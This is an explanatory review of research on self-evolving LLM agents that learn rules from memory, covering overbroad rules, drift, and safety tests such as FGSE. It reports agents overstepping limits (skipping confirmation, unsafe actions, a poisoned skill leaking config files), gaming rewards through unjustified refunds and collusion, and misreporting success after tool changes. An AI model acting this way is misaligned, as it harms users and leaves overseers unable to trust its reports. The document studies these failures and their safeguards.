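| The agent followed a sound rule and passed over a better one | 28 |
| No link to any rule | 171 |

Nearly half of the failures had no visible connection to memory, which is unsurprising given how much results vary between identical runs. Of the other 184, 114 involved sound rules and 70 involved wrong ones, so a developer who checks only whether each rule is true would miss most of the memory-related failures. These counts are approximate because the model that assigned the causes relied largely on the agent's written reasoning.

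In one case, an agent had to add all its user's friends and coworkers on a payment app. Its memory included a sound rule about requesting every page of a list, but it followed a different rule, about finding people in the contacts, and searched only once. The search returned the default five results, so the agent missed the other pages and never added the sixth friend.

### A scope wider than the evidence

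Another agent in the study had a rule that when a contact asks for information by text message, it should find the request and reply with the answer. One contact, Ronald, asked for an online order and a payment request. The agent completed both, then cited the rule and texted Ronald a confirmation that nobody had asked for. The verifier failed the task because the text had changed the phone's records.

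Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, give a precise definition of this kind of error. Let sc(H) be the situations in which the agent's history H justifies a behaviour, and sc(m) the situations that the written rule m covers. The rule is too broad if

sc(m) \ sc(H) ≠ ∅

which means that it covers at least one situation the history does not justify. An agent can also go wrong with a correctly written rule by acting on it outside its stated scope.

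Suppose the expense agent learns from claims under $50 that it can submit them without asking the employee to confirm. Larger claims are unaffected if the written rule includes the $50 limit and the agent follows it exactly. But if the rule omits the limit and 15% of claims are larger, the agent will wrongly skip confirmation on that 15%.

Liang and colleagues had agents do low-stakes coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, while a user told them to stop asking for confirmation. Of 599 notes the agents wrote afterwards, 93% were broader than the instruction. With such notes in memory, two Claude models took unsafe actions in 35% to 81% of high-stakes tests, compared with under 1% without memory. When given raw transcripts of the chores instead, which keep the original context, the models still took unsafe actions in 10% to 60% of tests. How broad a note was didn't reliably predict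 how the agent would behave, so developers have to test rules as well as read them.

The obvious remedy is to write down when a rule applies, but *After the Fix* (2026) treats the value of this as an open question and proposes a test. An agent would receive the same rules in three forms: unchanged, with a general reminder to check whether they apply, and with specific conditions taken from the original episodes. The test includes the reminder because the conditions might help only by making the agent more cautious.

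### A condition that every example shared

Sometimes an agent can't write down the missing condition because it held in every episode and nothing drew attention to it. If every receipt has been in dollars, the rule "enter the amount printed on the receipt" works until a receipt arrives in euros. After 200 receipts in dollars, the rule has a support of 200, but the agent has seen only one example of a currency.

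*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) examines this problem in the files of an agent that played games without instructions. Each game had a series of levels, and the agent recorded what it learned in notes and Python scripts. One script fixed the board size at 19 rows and 19 columns, and it stopped working on the next level, which had a different board. The agent could not have foreseen this from its record of the first level, because the board there never changed.

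The agent's worst errors came from reusing fixed values in a level where they no longer held. It eventually fixed this by replacing the fixed value with a parameter it had to set for each level. IBM's repair is similar, because the new rule makes the agent set the page limit instead of relying on an old assumption. Developers can also look for hidden conditions by collecting examples that differ in as many ways as possible, such as receipts from different countries and departments.

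### Credit for the wrong step

A verifier usually gives one verdict for a whole episode, so the agent has to guess which of its actions mattered. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, one task is to look at an object under a lamp. The task ends only when the lamp is on and the agent is holding the object beside it. From several successful episodes, an agent learned the mistaken rule that the object could also be on the table beside the lamp. In one of those episodes, the lamp was on from the fourth turn with a pencil beside it, but the task didn't end until the agent picked up the pencil on the eighth turn. An agent that followed the rule later turned on a lamp beside a vase, declared the task done and failed.

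The problem is harder when an agent changes several things at once. Suppose the expense agent responds to a rejection by converting the receipt to PDF and attaching it before choosing a category. If the report then succeeds, either change could be responsible, or both could be necessary. The agent could find out by trying each change alone, but not by repeating both together, even if the next twenty reports succeeded.

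*Engram* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a memory system for agents that tune neural networks at Meta. Each trial changes one or more settings, such as the learning rate or the size of a layer, and measures the effect on prediction error. Engram analyses trials that changed one setting separately from those that changed several. It states lessons from joint changes only as correlations and doesn't recommend them to the agent.

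Each lesson in Engram also has a scope, such as models of a particular design, and a range of starting values from which the change should help. Engram uses a lesson only if it predicts results better than Meta's standard tuning advice, including in sessions after those that produced it. The lesson must also draw on at least five different models and pass two independent reviews by language models. Requiring five models is stricter than requiring five trials, because five trials could all reflect a peculiarity of one model.

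### New tasks unlike the old ones

A rule can be correct and properly limited but still not help on new tasks if the failure it addresses rarely occurs in them. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), a memory built from failures on 16 tasks raised success on 86 new tasks by 9 to 17 percentage points, but two memories for airline customer service produced no clear gain because few of the new tasks still had the kind of failure they addressed.

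Lee and colleagues found a similar difference within AppWorld. On tasks that used familiar applications, three established memory methods raised the success rate from 75.4% to between 79.3% and 80.8%. On tasks that needed new applications, the success rate was 72.7% without memory and between 70.0% and 73.4% with it. The benefit of memory disappeared on these tasks, though the differences are too small to show that it did harm.

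A memory can still help on unfamiliar tasks. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) gave agents a fixed memory learned from another user's tasks, mostly in different domains, and found moderate gains. Engram's results suggest that judging which old evidence applies helps. For one advertising model, the history included 59 sessions from closely related models, and a simple list of past sessions sorted by performance worked as well as Engram. For another, all 299 past sessions came from dissimilar models, and Engram reduced prediction error by 1.46%, compared with 1.26% with the list and 1.11% without memory. Each figure is an average of only five sessions, and the experiment didn't test the five-model requirement separately.

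### Testing where a rule should not apply

More examples like the original ones can't reveal most of these errors. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers also test each rule on cases chosen to prove it wrong.

In an initial diagnostic study, an agent wrote a free-form lesson after each episode. The agent then attempted the original task and three other groups of tasks, with and without the lesson: tasks with the same underlying pattern, tasks that looked similar but called for different behaviour, and tasks it had already solved. Many lessons helped on tasks with the same pattern but did harm on tasks that only looked similar. Broad lessons did much more harm than specific ones. Keeping only the lessons that improved their original task didn't solve the problem, and errors built up as the agent added more lessons. Adding a condition to a harmful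 lesson often reduced the damage while preserving its benefit.

Their method, Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution (FGSE), writes each candidate rule in four parts: when it applies, what the agent should do, what effect should follow, and which verifier can check it. The agent then uses the rule temporarily on 8 tasks where it should help, 16 that test its limits, and 16 that the agent already solves. FGSE accepts the rule if it meets three conditions:

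G ≥ 0.03, F ≤ 0.05 and D ≤ 0.01

G is the average rise in score on the tasks where the rule should help. F is the share of the limit tests in which the rule lowers the score or doesn't have its expected effect. D is the average drop in score on tasks the agent already solves, counting gains as zero.

In one example, an agent learned to edit an existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". The rule raised scores by 10.4 points on the tasks it was meant to help, but it failed 3 of the 16 limit tests because it also affected requests to cancel an event or create a second one. FGSE allows one attempt to narrow a useful rule if a clearer condition could separate its successes from its failures. The revised rule applied only when exactly one event matched and the user wanted to change its time. It passed all 16 limit tests and still raised scores by 7.6 points.

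### Are sixteen tests enough?

A rule has to pass all 16 limit tests, because even one failure is a rate of 6.25%, which is too high. A rule that really fails in 10% of such cases would still pass all 16 about 19% of the time. The test for benefit is weaker. It requires a gain of 3 points, but with eight tasks, one run per task and pass-or-fail scores, a single extra success is a gain of 12.5 points. If identical runs disagree on a fifth of tasks, as they did at IBM, a useless rule would show at least that gain about one time in three.

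Tang and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a stricter form of the test, which applies the three thresholds to confidence bounds instead of the measured averages. For a rule with no failures in n limit tests, their upper bound on the true failure rate is

1 − e^(−L/n), where L = ln[(n + 1)M / α]

Here M is the number of candidate rules tested together and α is the error rate allowed for this bound. FGSE proposes up to three rules per episode. If the developers want 95% confidence overall and split the remaining 5% equally among the three conditions, α is 1.67%. After 16 clean tests, the bound is 39%, far above the permitted 5%. The table shows how many tests would be enough under the same assumptions.

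| Tasks | Required result | Tests used | Tests needed for the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule should help | Gain of at least 3 points | 8 | About 810, if it rescues one task in ten and harms none |
| Limits of the rule | At most 5% failures | 16 | 206 without a failure |
| Already solved | Loss of at most 1 point | 16 | 1,375 without a loss |

With eight tasks, the bound on the gain can't meet the threshold even if the rule turns all eight failures into successes. The number of solved tasks required is large partly because the formula is cautious and allows for partial scores. For a single rule with pass-or-fail results, the exact method described earlier needs 59 tests without a failure to show a failure rate of at most 5%, and 299 to show at most 1%. FGSE usually uses far fewer tasks than either method requires. In its experiments, FGSE compares the measured averages with the thresholds,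 so the guarantee doesn't cover the rules it accepted.

The guarantee also assumes random test cases, while FGSE picks the ones most likely to expose a fault. With about eight tests per rule, this exposed roughly twice as many bad rules as random selection did. But it can't expose a rule's faults on kinds of tasks that nobody thought to include.

### What the tests achieved

In one run, FGSE accepted 104 of 380 candidate rules. It rejected 101 others that showed enough benefit but failed an average of 22.8% of their limit tests. A developer who checked only for benefit would have accepted those 101 too.

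With DeepSeek-V3.1, FGSE completed an average of 78.8% of AppWorld tasks, compared with 68.2% for ACE, which keeps a growing list of entries. By Tang and colleagues' measure, 3.6% of the rules FGSE accepted were harmful, compared with 7.9% for ACE. The 3.6% figure may be too low, since ten of the fourteen benchmarks in their breakdown have higher rates, up to 13.1%.

They also removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time.

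| Version | AppWorld tasks completed | Limit tests failed | Harmful rules accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 78.8% | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| Free-form rules | 72.9% | 16.7% | 11.3% |
| No tests of benefit | 74.9% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| No limit tests | 75.8% | 18.6% | 10.6% |
| No tests on solved tasks | 76.9% | 8.9% | 8.1% |
| No narrowing of rules | 75.4% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| A model's judgement instead of verifiers | 74.1% | 13.8% | 9.4% |

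Writing rules in free form did the most damage, which supports stating conditions explicitly. The result doesn't settle the question raised by *After the Fix*, because the four-part format also specifies an expected effect and a verifier, which may also have helped. Without narrowing, FGSE accepted few additional harmful rules but completed fewer tasks, probably because it had to reject useful rules that narrowing could have repaired.

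### Letting the agent check the source

Some bad rules will pass any practical test, but the agent may still catch them when it uses them. WikiTrace, Lee and colleagues' system, links each rule to a summary of its original episode and to the full trajectory. It prompts the agent to consult these if a rule lacks detail, conflicts with another rule or came from a failed episode, or if an action doesn't work. An agent with the faulty lamp rule could look up the pencil episode and see that the task hadn't ended when the lamp came on.

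Across eight sets of tasks, the agent's average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the rules alone and 90.2 with the links. With the rules alone, it failed 6.5% of the tasks that it usually solved without memory. The links reduced this to 4.5% and halved the number of failures that Lee and colleagues traced to wrong or out-of-scope rules. When run again without memory, the agent failed 9.7% of those tasks, so some failures would have occurred anyway.

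Checking the source seems to explain only part of the improvement. Even when the agent didn't open any past episodes, it did better than the agent given only the rules. It also reported using 19% to 28% fewer rules in those runs, so the instruction to check may have made it more selective. The links added about 17% to the cost of each task.

### When the tasks come in a different order

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two of the same memory methods, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, on web-browsing tasks in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*. They ran each experiment three times with GPT-5-mini and gave the methods the true outcome of every task. Even so, memory increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. On one set of map-website tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs grew from 2.8 to 8.3 percentage points.

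The order of tasks mattered too. Benchmarks often list easier tasks first, which gives an agent simple successes to learn from before it meets harder problems. Tasks in a workplace, such as processing expense reports, won't reliably arrive in that order. In WebArena's usual order, ReasoningBank raised the average success rate by 1.5 points, which could be chance. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank lowered the rate by 4.5 points.

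Many of the rules were reasonable advice for a different environment. The agent could use only a web browser, but its memory contained repeated advice to use programming interfaces. Other rules required asking the user for confirmation, which the test didn't allow, and the agent could then wait until time ran out. When the map website was slow, the agent sometimes estimated a route's length from the straight-line distance. This occasionally gave the right answer, so the agent saved it as a rule and reused it in later tasks.

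Ye and colleagues then told the model that wrote the rules how the verifier scored each task, which actions had failed, and what the agent could and couldn't do. This recovered 31% of the performance lost in the shuffled orders. The agent still did worse than it had without memory, and the researchers don't know what caused the rest of the loss.

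## How can learned rules pull an agent away from its intended behaviour?

IBM's faulty rule about list pages was discovered because it made the agent fail a task. A faulty rule that raises the agent's score is much harder to catch. More examples then only make the agent more confident in a rule that people don't want, as with the expense agent's "miscellaneous" rule. The result is drift, in which the agent's behaviour moves away from what its designers or users intended.

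Suppose a company's support agent learns from customer ratings. Customers give a high rating after 90% of complaints that end with a refund and 60% of those that don't. The agent writes the rule "offer unhappy customers a refund" based on a few early successes. Only 30% of these refunds are justified under the company's policy.

The rule would easily pass the tests described so far. By the earlier formula for comparing two versions, about 32 conversations with each are enough to detect a rise from 60% to 90%. But if the company treats the share of high ratings as the share of refunds it would approve, its error is

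p̂ − p = (p̂ − q) + (q − p)

Here p̂ is the share of refunds that have earned a high rating so far, q is the long-run share (90%), and p is the share that the company would approve (30%). The first difference, p̂ − q, is sampling error, which is typically about 9 points after 10 refunds, 3 after 100 and 1 after 1,000. The second difference, q − p, stays at 60 points however many refunds the agent grants. Because refunds do raise ratings, requiring more evidence would delay the agent's adoption of the rule but not prevent it.

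A person who compared a few refunds with the policy would find the problem much sooner. If 70% of refunds are unjustified, someone who reads five at random has a 99.8% chance of finding at least one unjustified refund.

### Learning from a single refund

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use a similar example to illustrate "misevolution", in which an agent's efforts to improve itself lead to unintended and harmful behaviour. They simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent running on Qwen2.5-72B, and gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its answers stayed about as safe as at the start until round 60, when their safety dropped sharply. They found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating.

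One rewarded episode may therefore be enough to change an agent's behaviour. But this was a single run with ten test requests at each point, and the logs can't show what would have happened without that refund.

Shao and colleagues got firmer evidence by writing the agent's history themselves. Each of their 40 cases contained past actions, the feedback on those actions and a new request. In one medical case, the agent offered only reassurance and breathing exercises to a user who had been shot. Across seven models, 71.8% of responses were unsafe with these histories, compared with none without them. The histories caused the failures, but the researchers designed them to mislead, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower.

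*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of biased feedback from that of misleading memories. It gave nine models a mix of correct and misleading memories, then three rounds of related tasks, and added each response to the memory. In some runs, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and criticised caution. The table shows the average share of unsafe responses, recalculated from each model's results because two averages in the paper's text don't match those results.

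| Tasks and feedback | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, no feedback | 76% | 78% | 75% |
| Questions, biased feedback | 76% | 84% | 86% |
| Workflows, no feedback | 76% | 82% | 84% |
| Workflows, biased feedback | 75% | 86% | 90% |

On questions, the share of unsafe results rose by about 10 percentage points with feedback and hardly changed without it. In workflows, where the agent used tools such as email, the share rose with or without feedback. The later workflow tasks were probably harder, since two Qwen models became less safe from round to round even with no memory. Comparing results within the third round avoids this problem. In that comparison, biased feedback raised the unsafe share by about 10 points on questions and 6 in workflows.

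In workflows, the two Qwen models were also about as unsafe without memory as with it. But on questions, the misleading memories caused much of the unsafe behaviour. In the first round, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers 67% of the time with them and 27% without.

### Copying past episodes, errors included

An agent can also drift without a biased user if it copies its own mistakes. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents: one that writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one that plans a car's path, and one that identifies attacks on networked devices. Each used similar past tasks from its memory as examples. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's answer resembled the stored answer. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following.

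Copying a stored answer helps if the answer was right. In an experiment to measure how much this matters, each agent started with 100 to 180 prepared records, and the rules for which new episodes it could add varied. The table gives the success rates.

| New episodes stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
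| Those a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The hospital agent that stored everything ended with 2,411 records and did worse than the one that kept only its original 100. With an accurate filter, the hospital agent stored about 1,000 records and more than doubled its success rate. Storing only the records that a model approved helped the hospital agent a great deal, but it left the driving agent worse off than if it had stored nothing new. The strictest filter used known answers, which an agent would seldom have in real use.

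Xiong and colleagues also tested whether errors in memory caused the harm. They gave the driving agent the same retrieved episodes but replaced its stored paths with correct ones. The agent performed better with the correct paths from the start. The gap between the two versions widened when the agent stored everything or relied on a model's approval, but it closed after about 2,000 tasks with the strict filter. Because the researchers changed only the stored paths, this is good evidence that errors in memory cause later errors.

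### Rules that create their own support

A rule can also influence the evidence that later appears to support it. Once the support agent follows its refund rule, each refund adds a trajectory from which a model could derive the same rule. If a model does this for each of 20 refunds, the rule's support grows from 1 to 21, although the agent granted those refunds because of the rule. If the company then deletes the rule, the trajectories remain, and the agent may relearn the rule from them. StepLearn avoids counting this kind of evidence by hiding a rule from the agent while testing the rule's prediction.

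Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this process error reproduction. It has four links:

old rule → new trajectory → retrieved records → new rule

The proposed remedy, Anti-Persistence, stores trajectories and outcomes but never rules. For each new task, it looks up to ten similar tasks to see which way of using past experience worked best. It can show the agent the raw trajectories, or have a model extract useful actions from successes, write a plan based on successes, or write warnings based on failures. The model normally works from up to five trajectories. The agent uses the guidance once, and the system then discards it. An error can still remain in the stored trajectories, but it won't be saved as a ready-made rule.

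Wang and colleagues compared Anti-Persistence with other kinds of memory on household chores, online shopping and science experiments, using three models. After ten rounds of 50 training tasks, the average success rate on held-out tasks was 59.9% with Anti-Persistence, 53.5% with stored trajectories, 49.0% with stored rules and 49.3% with both trajectories and rules. Anti-Persistence also needed the fewest model calls on average.

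A more direct test changed Anti-Persistence so that it kept its guidance for later tasks. Success rates fell in all four settings tested. On household chores, the rate dropped from 54.7% to 26.7% with Llama 4 Scout, but only from 96.0% to 92.7% with Qwen3-Coder-Next. Storing the guidance therefore did harm, but not necessarily because the agent reproduced errors. Guidance written for one task may suit later tasks badly.

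Two further experiments varied the content of the stored rules. On 30 AppWorld tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time without rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with wrong ones. It completed just one fewer task with wrong rules than with none, but the experiment didn't test whether wrong rules led to new wrong rules. In the shopping simulation, having GPT-5.5 screen each rule before storage raised success from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the screened rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%, so a rule that passes screening can still be worse than no stored rule.

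The evidence for error reproduction is correlational. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule if the agent's success rate was at least 5 points lower on tasks where it retrieved that rule. In most of the six settings, new rules were more likely to be flagged, by up to 55 percentage points, if they came from episodes in which the agent had seen a flagged rule. However, difficult tasks could get both the old and new rules flagged even if no error passed between them, and Wang and colleagues don't claim to have shown cause. Researchers could test the idea directly by planting a wrong rule, deleting it after several tasks, and checking whether the agent writes it again.

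### Habits learned on easy tasks

Even accurate feedback can mislead an agent if it comes mostly from easy tasks. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, studied this with mathematics problems that an agent could solve by writing code or by reasoning alone. They call it "alignment tipping" when recent rewards come to outweigh the behaviour the agent learned in training.

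A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Writing code cost 0.7 units, and reasoning alone cost 0.2. If the agent can solve an easy problem with or without code, skipping the code raises its payoff from 0.5 to 1.0. On a hard problem, code is worth the extra cost if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. An agent that sees only easy problems will correctly learn to skip code on them, but may then skip it on hard problems too.

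Han and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to use code appropriately, then showed it one easy problem in the first round, two in the second and so on, testing it on hard problems each time. A version trained by reinforcement learning wrote code for 57.3% of hard problems at the start and 17.2% after five rounds, while its accuracy on them fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. Without that training, the model's accuracy fell only from 54.8% to 50.3%. The drop in code use is clearer than the harm it did to accuracy, because the trained version still scored 52.2% in the fourth round, when it used code on only 22.3% of hard problems.

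Early luck can have lasting effects when agents learn from one another. In another experiment, eight agents each decided whether to collude. Colluders' capital grew by 20% if at least four agents colluded and shrank by 20% otherwise, while the other agents' capital stayed the same. After training against collusion, 35.7% of agents still colluded at first. If each agent decided independently, there would be a 31% chance that at least four colluded in the first round and were rewarded for it. In one run, five colluded, then seven, then all eight. When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts usually failed, and collusion often fell to almost nothing by the third round.

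Training held up better in a bargaining game, where half a dozen rounds of negotiation gave agents reasons to abandon their assigned side. A version of Qwen3-4B trained to keep to its side rarely failed to do so, and its failures didn't become more frequent as the game went on, while the untrained model's did.

### Harmless tasks and weaker refusals

An agent can also become less safe by learning from ordinary successful work, without the errors or misleading rewards in the experiments described so far. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B learn strategies from three rounds of standard software tasks. With those strategies in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and the share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

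Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this more widely in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Seven models built memories from harmless web or household tasks, then received harmful requests. On one set of web requests, GPT-4o carried out 50% with memory, up from 37% without it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 23%, up from 17%. Claude's six-point rise could be chance, but the share rose in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark.

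A longer prompt doesn't explain the result, because GPT-4o carried out 51% of the web requests when it used memories that it updated as it worked, but only 38% when Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. Retrieving more memories at a time also made GPT-4o less safe. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the memories describe how to get things done and include little about when to refuse. But 18% to 39% of the new failures on household tasks, depending on the model, occurred mainly because the memory helped the agent produce correctly formatted actions. The agents had therefore partly become better at carrying out any request, including harmful ones.

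Hamm and Zhang's simulations showed small losses building up over many accepted changes, but most of the damage to the household agents came early. Zhao and colleagues tested these agents after every 20 tasks and found that unsafe behaviour rose sharply near the start, then levelled off above its original rate. Safety declined further in longer runs of over 800 tasks. A support threshold of two or three examples would do little to prevent this, because the individual memories were harmless and often correct.

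### How many bad examples does it take?

In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) varied the number of harmful tasks an agent learned from. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address and save it as the team's standard. Much later, another user asks for the standard scripts, and the agent includes the one that leaks the files.

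Their main experiment combined four agents, all running on MiniMax-M2.7, with several methods for saving skills, which are rules written as detailed procedures. Each agent attempted nine harmful tasks and nine related harmless ones, then three new harmless tasks with only its saved skills available. All 21 combinations of agent and method saved unsafe skills. In the final three tasks, 19 retrieved those skills and 15 caused harm.

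For two of these combinations, Mao and colleagues stopped the learning after different numbers of harmful tasks. Harm occurred in 16.0% of the final tasks after no harmful tasks, 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. Most of the increase therefore came with the first three. The later rise amounts to nine more cases of harm in 150 final tasks, which could be chance. The 16.0% rate is puzzling, however, because agents that saved no skills caused almost no harm.

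When Mao and colleagues replaced every harmful task in their main experiment with a harmless one, average harm in the final tasks fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' results, because Mao and colleagues tested whether an agent would cause harm during an innocent task, while Zhao and colleagues tested whether it would obey a harmful request. Harmless experience seems to weaken refusals without often making an agent cause harm unprompted.

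With some models, a few bad examples can also affect behaviour on unrelated topics. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports, then asked it 64 questions, many of them on other subjects. Less than 1% of its responses were harmful when they presented the advice as documents to consult, but the share was 30 to 32 percentage points higher when they presented the same text as the assistant's earlier answers. In the latter case, for example, the model told someone who felt isolated abroad to cut off their social support.

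The number of examples mattered less than the model's instructions for using them. With financial advice, the effect was strongest at two to eight examples and weakened in longer prompts, as the model refused more often. Asking the model to continue in the style of the documents raised harmful responses from 0% to 68%. The same request had no effect when the documents contained sound advice.

Most of the other models were less vulnerable. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller effect, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. Several open-weight models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples. Liu and colleagues did not store any of these examples in an agent's memory, so their results suggest a risk for agents that imitate past trajectories but don't measure it.

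### Safeguards that helped

If presentation affects how agents use memories, developers can label the memories as records to consult. Liu and colleagues labelled the examples as untrusted evidence in a system message, which has priority over the user's text. Harmful responses fell from between 40% and 56% to zero in all four tests. Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references and decide for themselves, with weaker results. Unsafe responses in their 40 cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%, and the coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

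Storing examples of refusal helps too. Zhao and colleagues mixed 50 harmful tasks into an agent's experience. When its memory included refusals of those tasks, unsafe behaviour rose much less, but the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks because it had become too ready to refuse.

Another approach is to let the agent correct its memory. Xie and colleagues gave models a tool for rewriting misleading entries and, for the question tasks, a web search for checking them. With these tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of unsafe answers in the first round fell from 67% to 19%. Under biased feedback, the rate rose to 30% by the third round, compared with 80% without the tools. In workflows, where the agent had no web search, the rewriting tool lowered the first-round rate only from 75% to 54%.

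SafeEvolve, a method from Mao and colleagues, uses a model to inspect each new skill and delete or narrow any unsafe steps. It also tracks the results of each skill's use and retires skills linked to harm. With the agent OpenClaw, this reduced harm in the final tasks from 21.3% to 4.0%, but it also reduced task completion from 53.3% to 40.7%. A second version, which checks that a repaired skill still works on harmless tasks, reduced harm to 5.3% and kept completion at 52.0%. SecureClaw, an existing security tool that audits the agent using fixed rules, did at least as well, with 4.7% harm and 60.0% completion.

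These filters check for dangerous steps, such as leaking a file. They would probably allow the support agent's refund rule, because granting refunds is part of the agent's job.

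## When should a trusted rule be retested or dropped?

A rule that used to work can fail when the software it applies to changes. Suppose "attach the receipt before choosing a category" has worked on 200 expense reports, and then an update makes the accounts software discard attachments whenever someone picks a category. The 200 successes are now poor evidence that the rule will work on the next report.

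*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured how unannounced changes to a tool affect agents that learned the old version. Six models learned to use simple office tools, and the researchers then changed one detail of a tool. In one case, a calendar's "attendees" field became "guests". An agent that had used the old version still wrote "attendees". The calendar accepted the request but ignored the field, so the agent told the user that the meeting was scheduled, although the stored event had no participants. When the documentation didn't explain what a tool's values meant, agents succeeded on 100% of tasks with current experience, 63% with no experience and 23% with outdated experience.

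More experience made agents less likely to succeed after a change. With complete documentation, their success rate was 46% after one earlier task, 33% after three and 26% after ten.

Users change as well. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which new information makes an agent's memory about a user out of date. Models often accepted a question's outdated assumptions and struggled to recognize when one change should invalidate related memories. If a company replaces the agent's model, a rule that corrected the old model's bad habit may also be useless to the new one.

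### How much history to keep

The simplest way to discount old evidence is a sliding window, which counts only the last W uses of a rule. A long window reduces noise but may include results from before a change. Suppose a rule's success rate fell from 90% to 70% 20 uses ago. The table shows how well windows of different lengths estimate the current rate. The total error combines random error with error from outdated results.

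| Uses counted | Average estimate | Random error, points | Total error, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| 20 | 70% | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| 40 | 80% | 6.1 | 11.7 |
| 100 | 86% | 3.4 | 16.4 |

The company won't know when the change happened, so it has to choose a window based on how fast it expects things to change. If the success rate p declines steadily by d per use, the best window is about

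W = [2p(1 − p) / d²]^(1/3)

For a rate near 80% that falls by 0.2 points per use, the best window is 43 uses. If the rate falls ten times more slowly, the best window is 200 uses.

Exponential decay reduces the weight of old results gradually. After each use, the agent updates its estimate z of the success rate:

new z = (1 − b) × old z + b × x

Here x is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and b is the weight of the newest result. With b at 0.1, all results before the last 20 make up 12% of the total weight.

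The effective sample size here is the number of equally weighted results whose average would be as noisy as the weighted average. Over a long record it is (2 − b)/b, or 19 when b is 0.1. Another common definition is the sum of the weights when the newest result is given a weight of 1, which is 1/b, or 10.

Discounting therefore limits how much an agent can ever trust a rule. With b at 0.1, even thousands of uses without a failure count as only about 19, and 19 successes in a row give an exact lower bound of only 85%. Showing that a rule is 90% reliable requires 29 successes in a row, so b can be no higher than about 0.067. Showing 95% reliability requires 59, which means lowering b to about 0.033, and a lower b makes the estimate slower to respond to a real change.

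*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes decay based on recency as a common way for agents to forget, but it can erase rules about rare situations. If evidence loses half its weight every month, the evidence for a rule about year-end reports will have almost no weight when the agent needs the rule again a year later.

### Noticing a decline

An agent can also test for a decline by comparing two explanations of its recent results, that the rule still works 90% of the time or that it now works only 70% of the time. A failure is three times as likely under the second explanation (0.3/0.1), while a success is 0.78 times as likely (0.7/0.9). The agent multiplies these ratios together as results arrive and raises an alarm when the product reaches 20.

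If the rule has really fallen to 70%, the logarithm of the product rises on average by

0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) = 0.154

per use. Since ln 20 is about 3.0, the alarm should take about 19.5 uses. The actual average is about 22, because the product usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it.

That figure assumes the test begins when the rule declines. If the test had already been running for 100 uses at 90%, the product would typically be so low that an alarm would take about 95 more uses. The usual fix is to reset the product to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The average delay is then at most about 17 uses, but a rule that still works will set off a false alarm roughly once every 240 uses, so an alarm is a reason to retest a rule rather than delete it.

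Small declines take many more uses to detect than large ones. By the same formula, a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 67 uses to detect, while a fall to 50% takes about 6. StepLearn withdraws a web rule only when its precision drops below 25%, so it would almost never catch a fall to 70%.

The test also needs accurate outcomes. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, agents with complete documentation reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs after a change. A verifier that relied on those reports would have counted nearly every failure as a confirmation.

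Telling agents that the tool had changed raised their success rate only from 46% to 50%. Telling them to read back what the tool had stored raised it to 91%, but they then needed 6.5 model calls per task, compared with 2.9 for agents whose experience was current. When the documentation was incomplete, reading back raised success from 23% to 69%, while telling agents to consult the documentation barely helped.

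### Withholding a rule to test it

A decline may mean that the reports have become harder, not that the rule is at fault. Without the rule, the agent might succeed on only half of them. Conversely, if an update lets employees complete the form in any order, the rule may keep an excellent record even though it no longer has any effect. An agent that always follows a rule can't detect either situation because it has no recent results without the rule.

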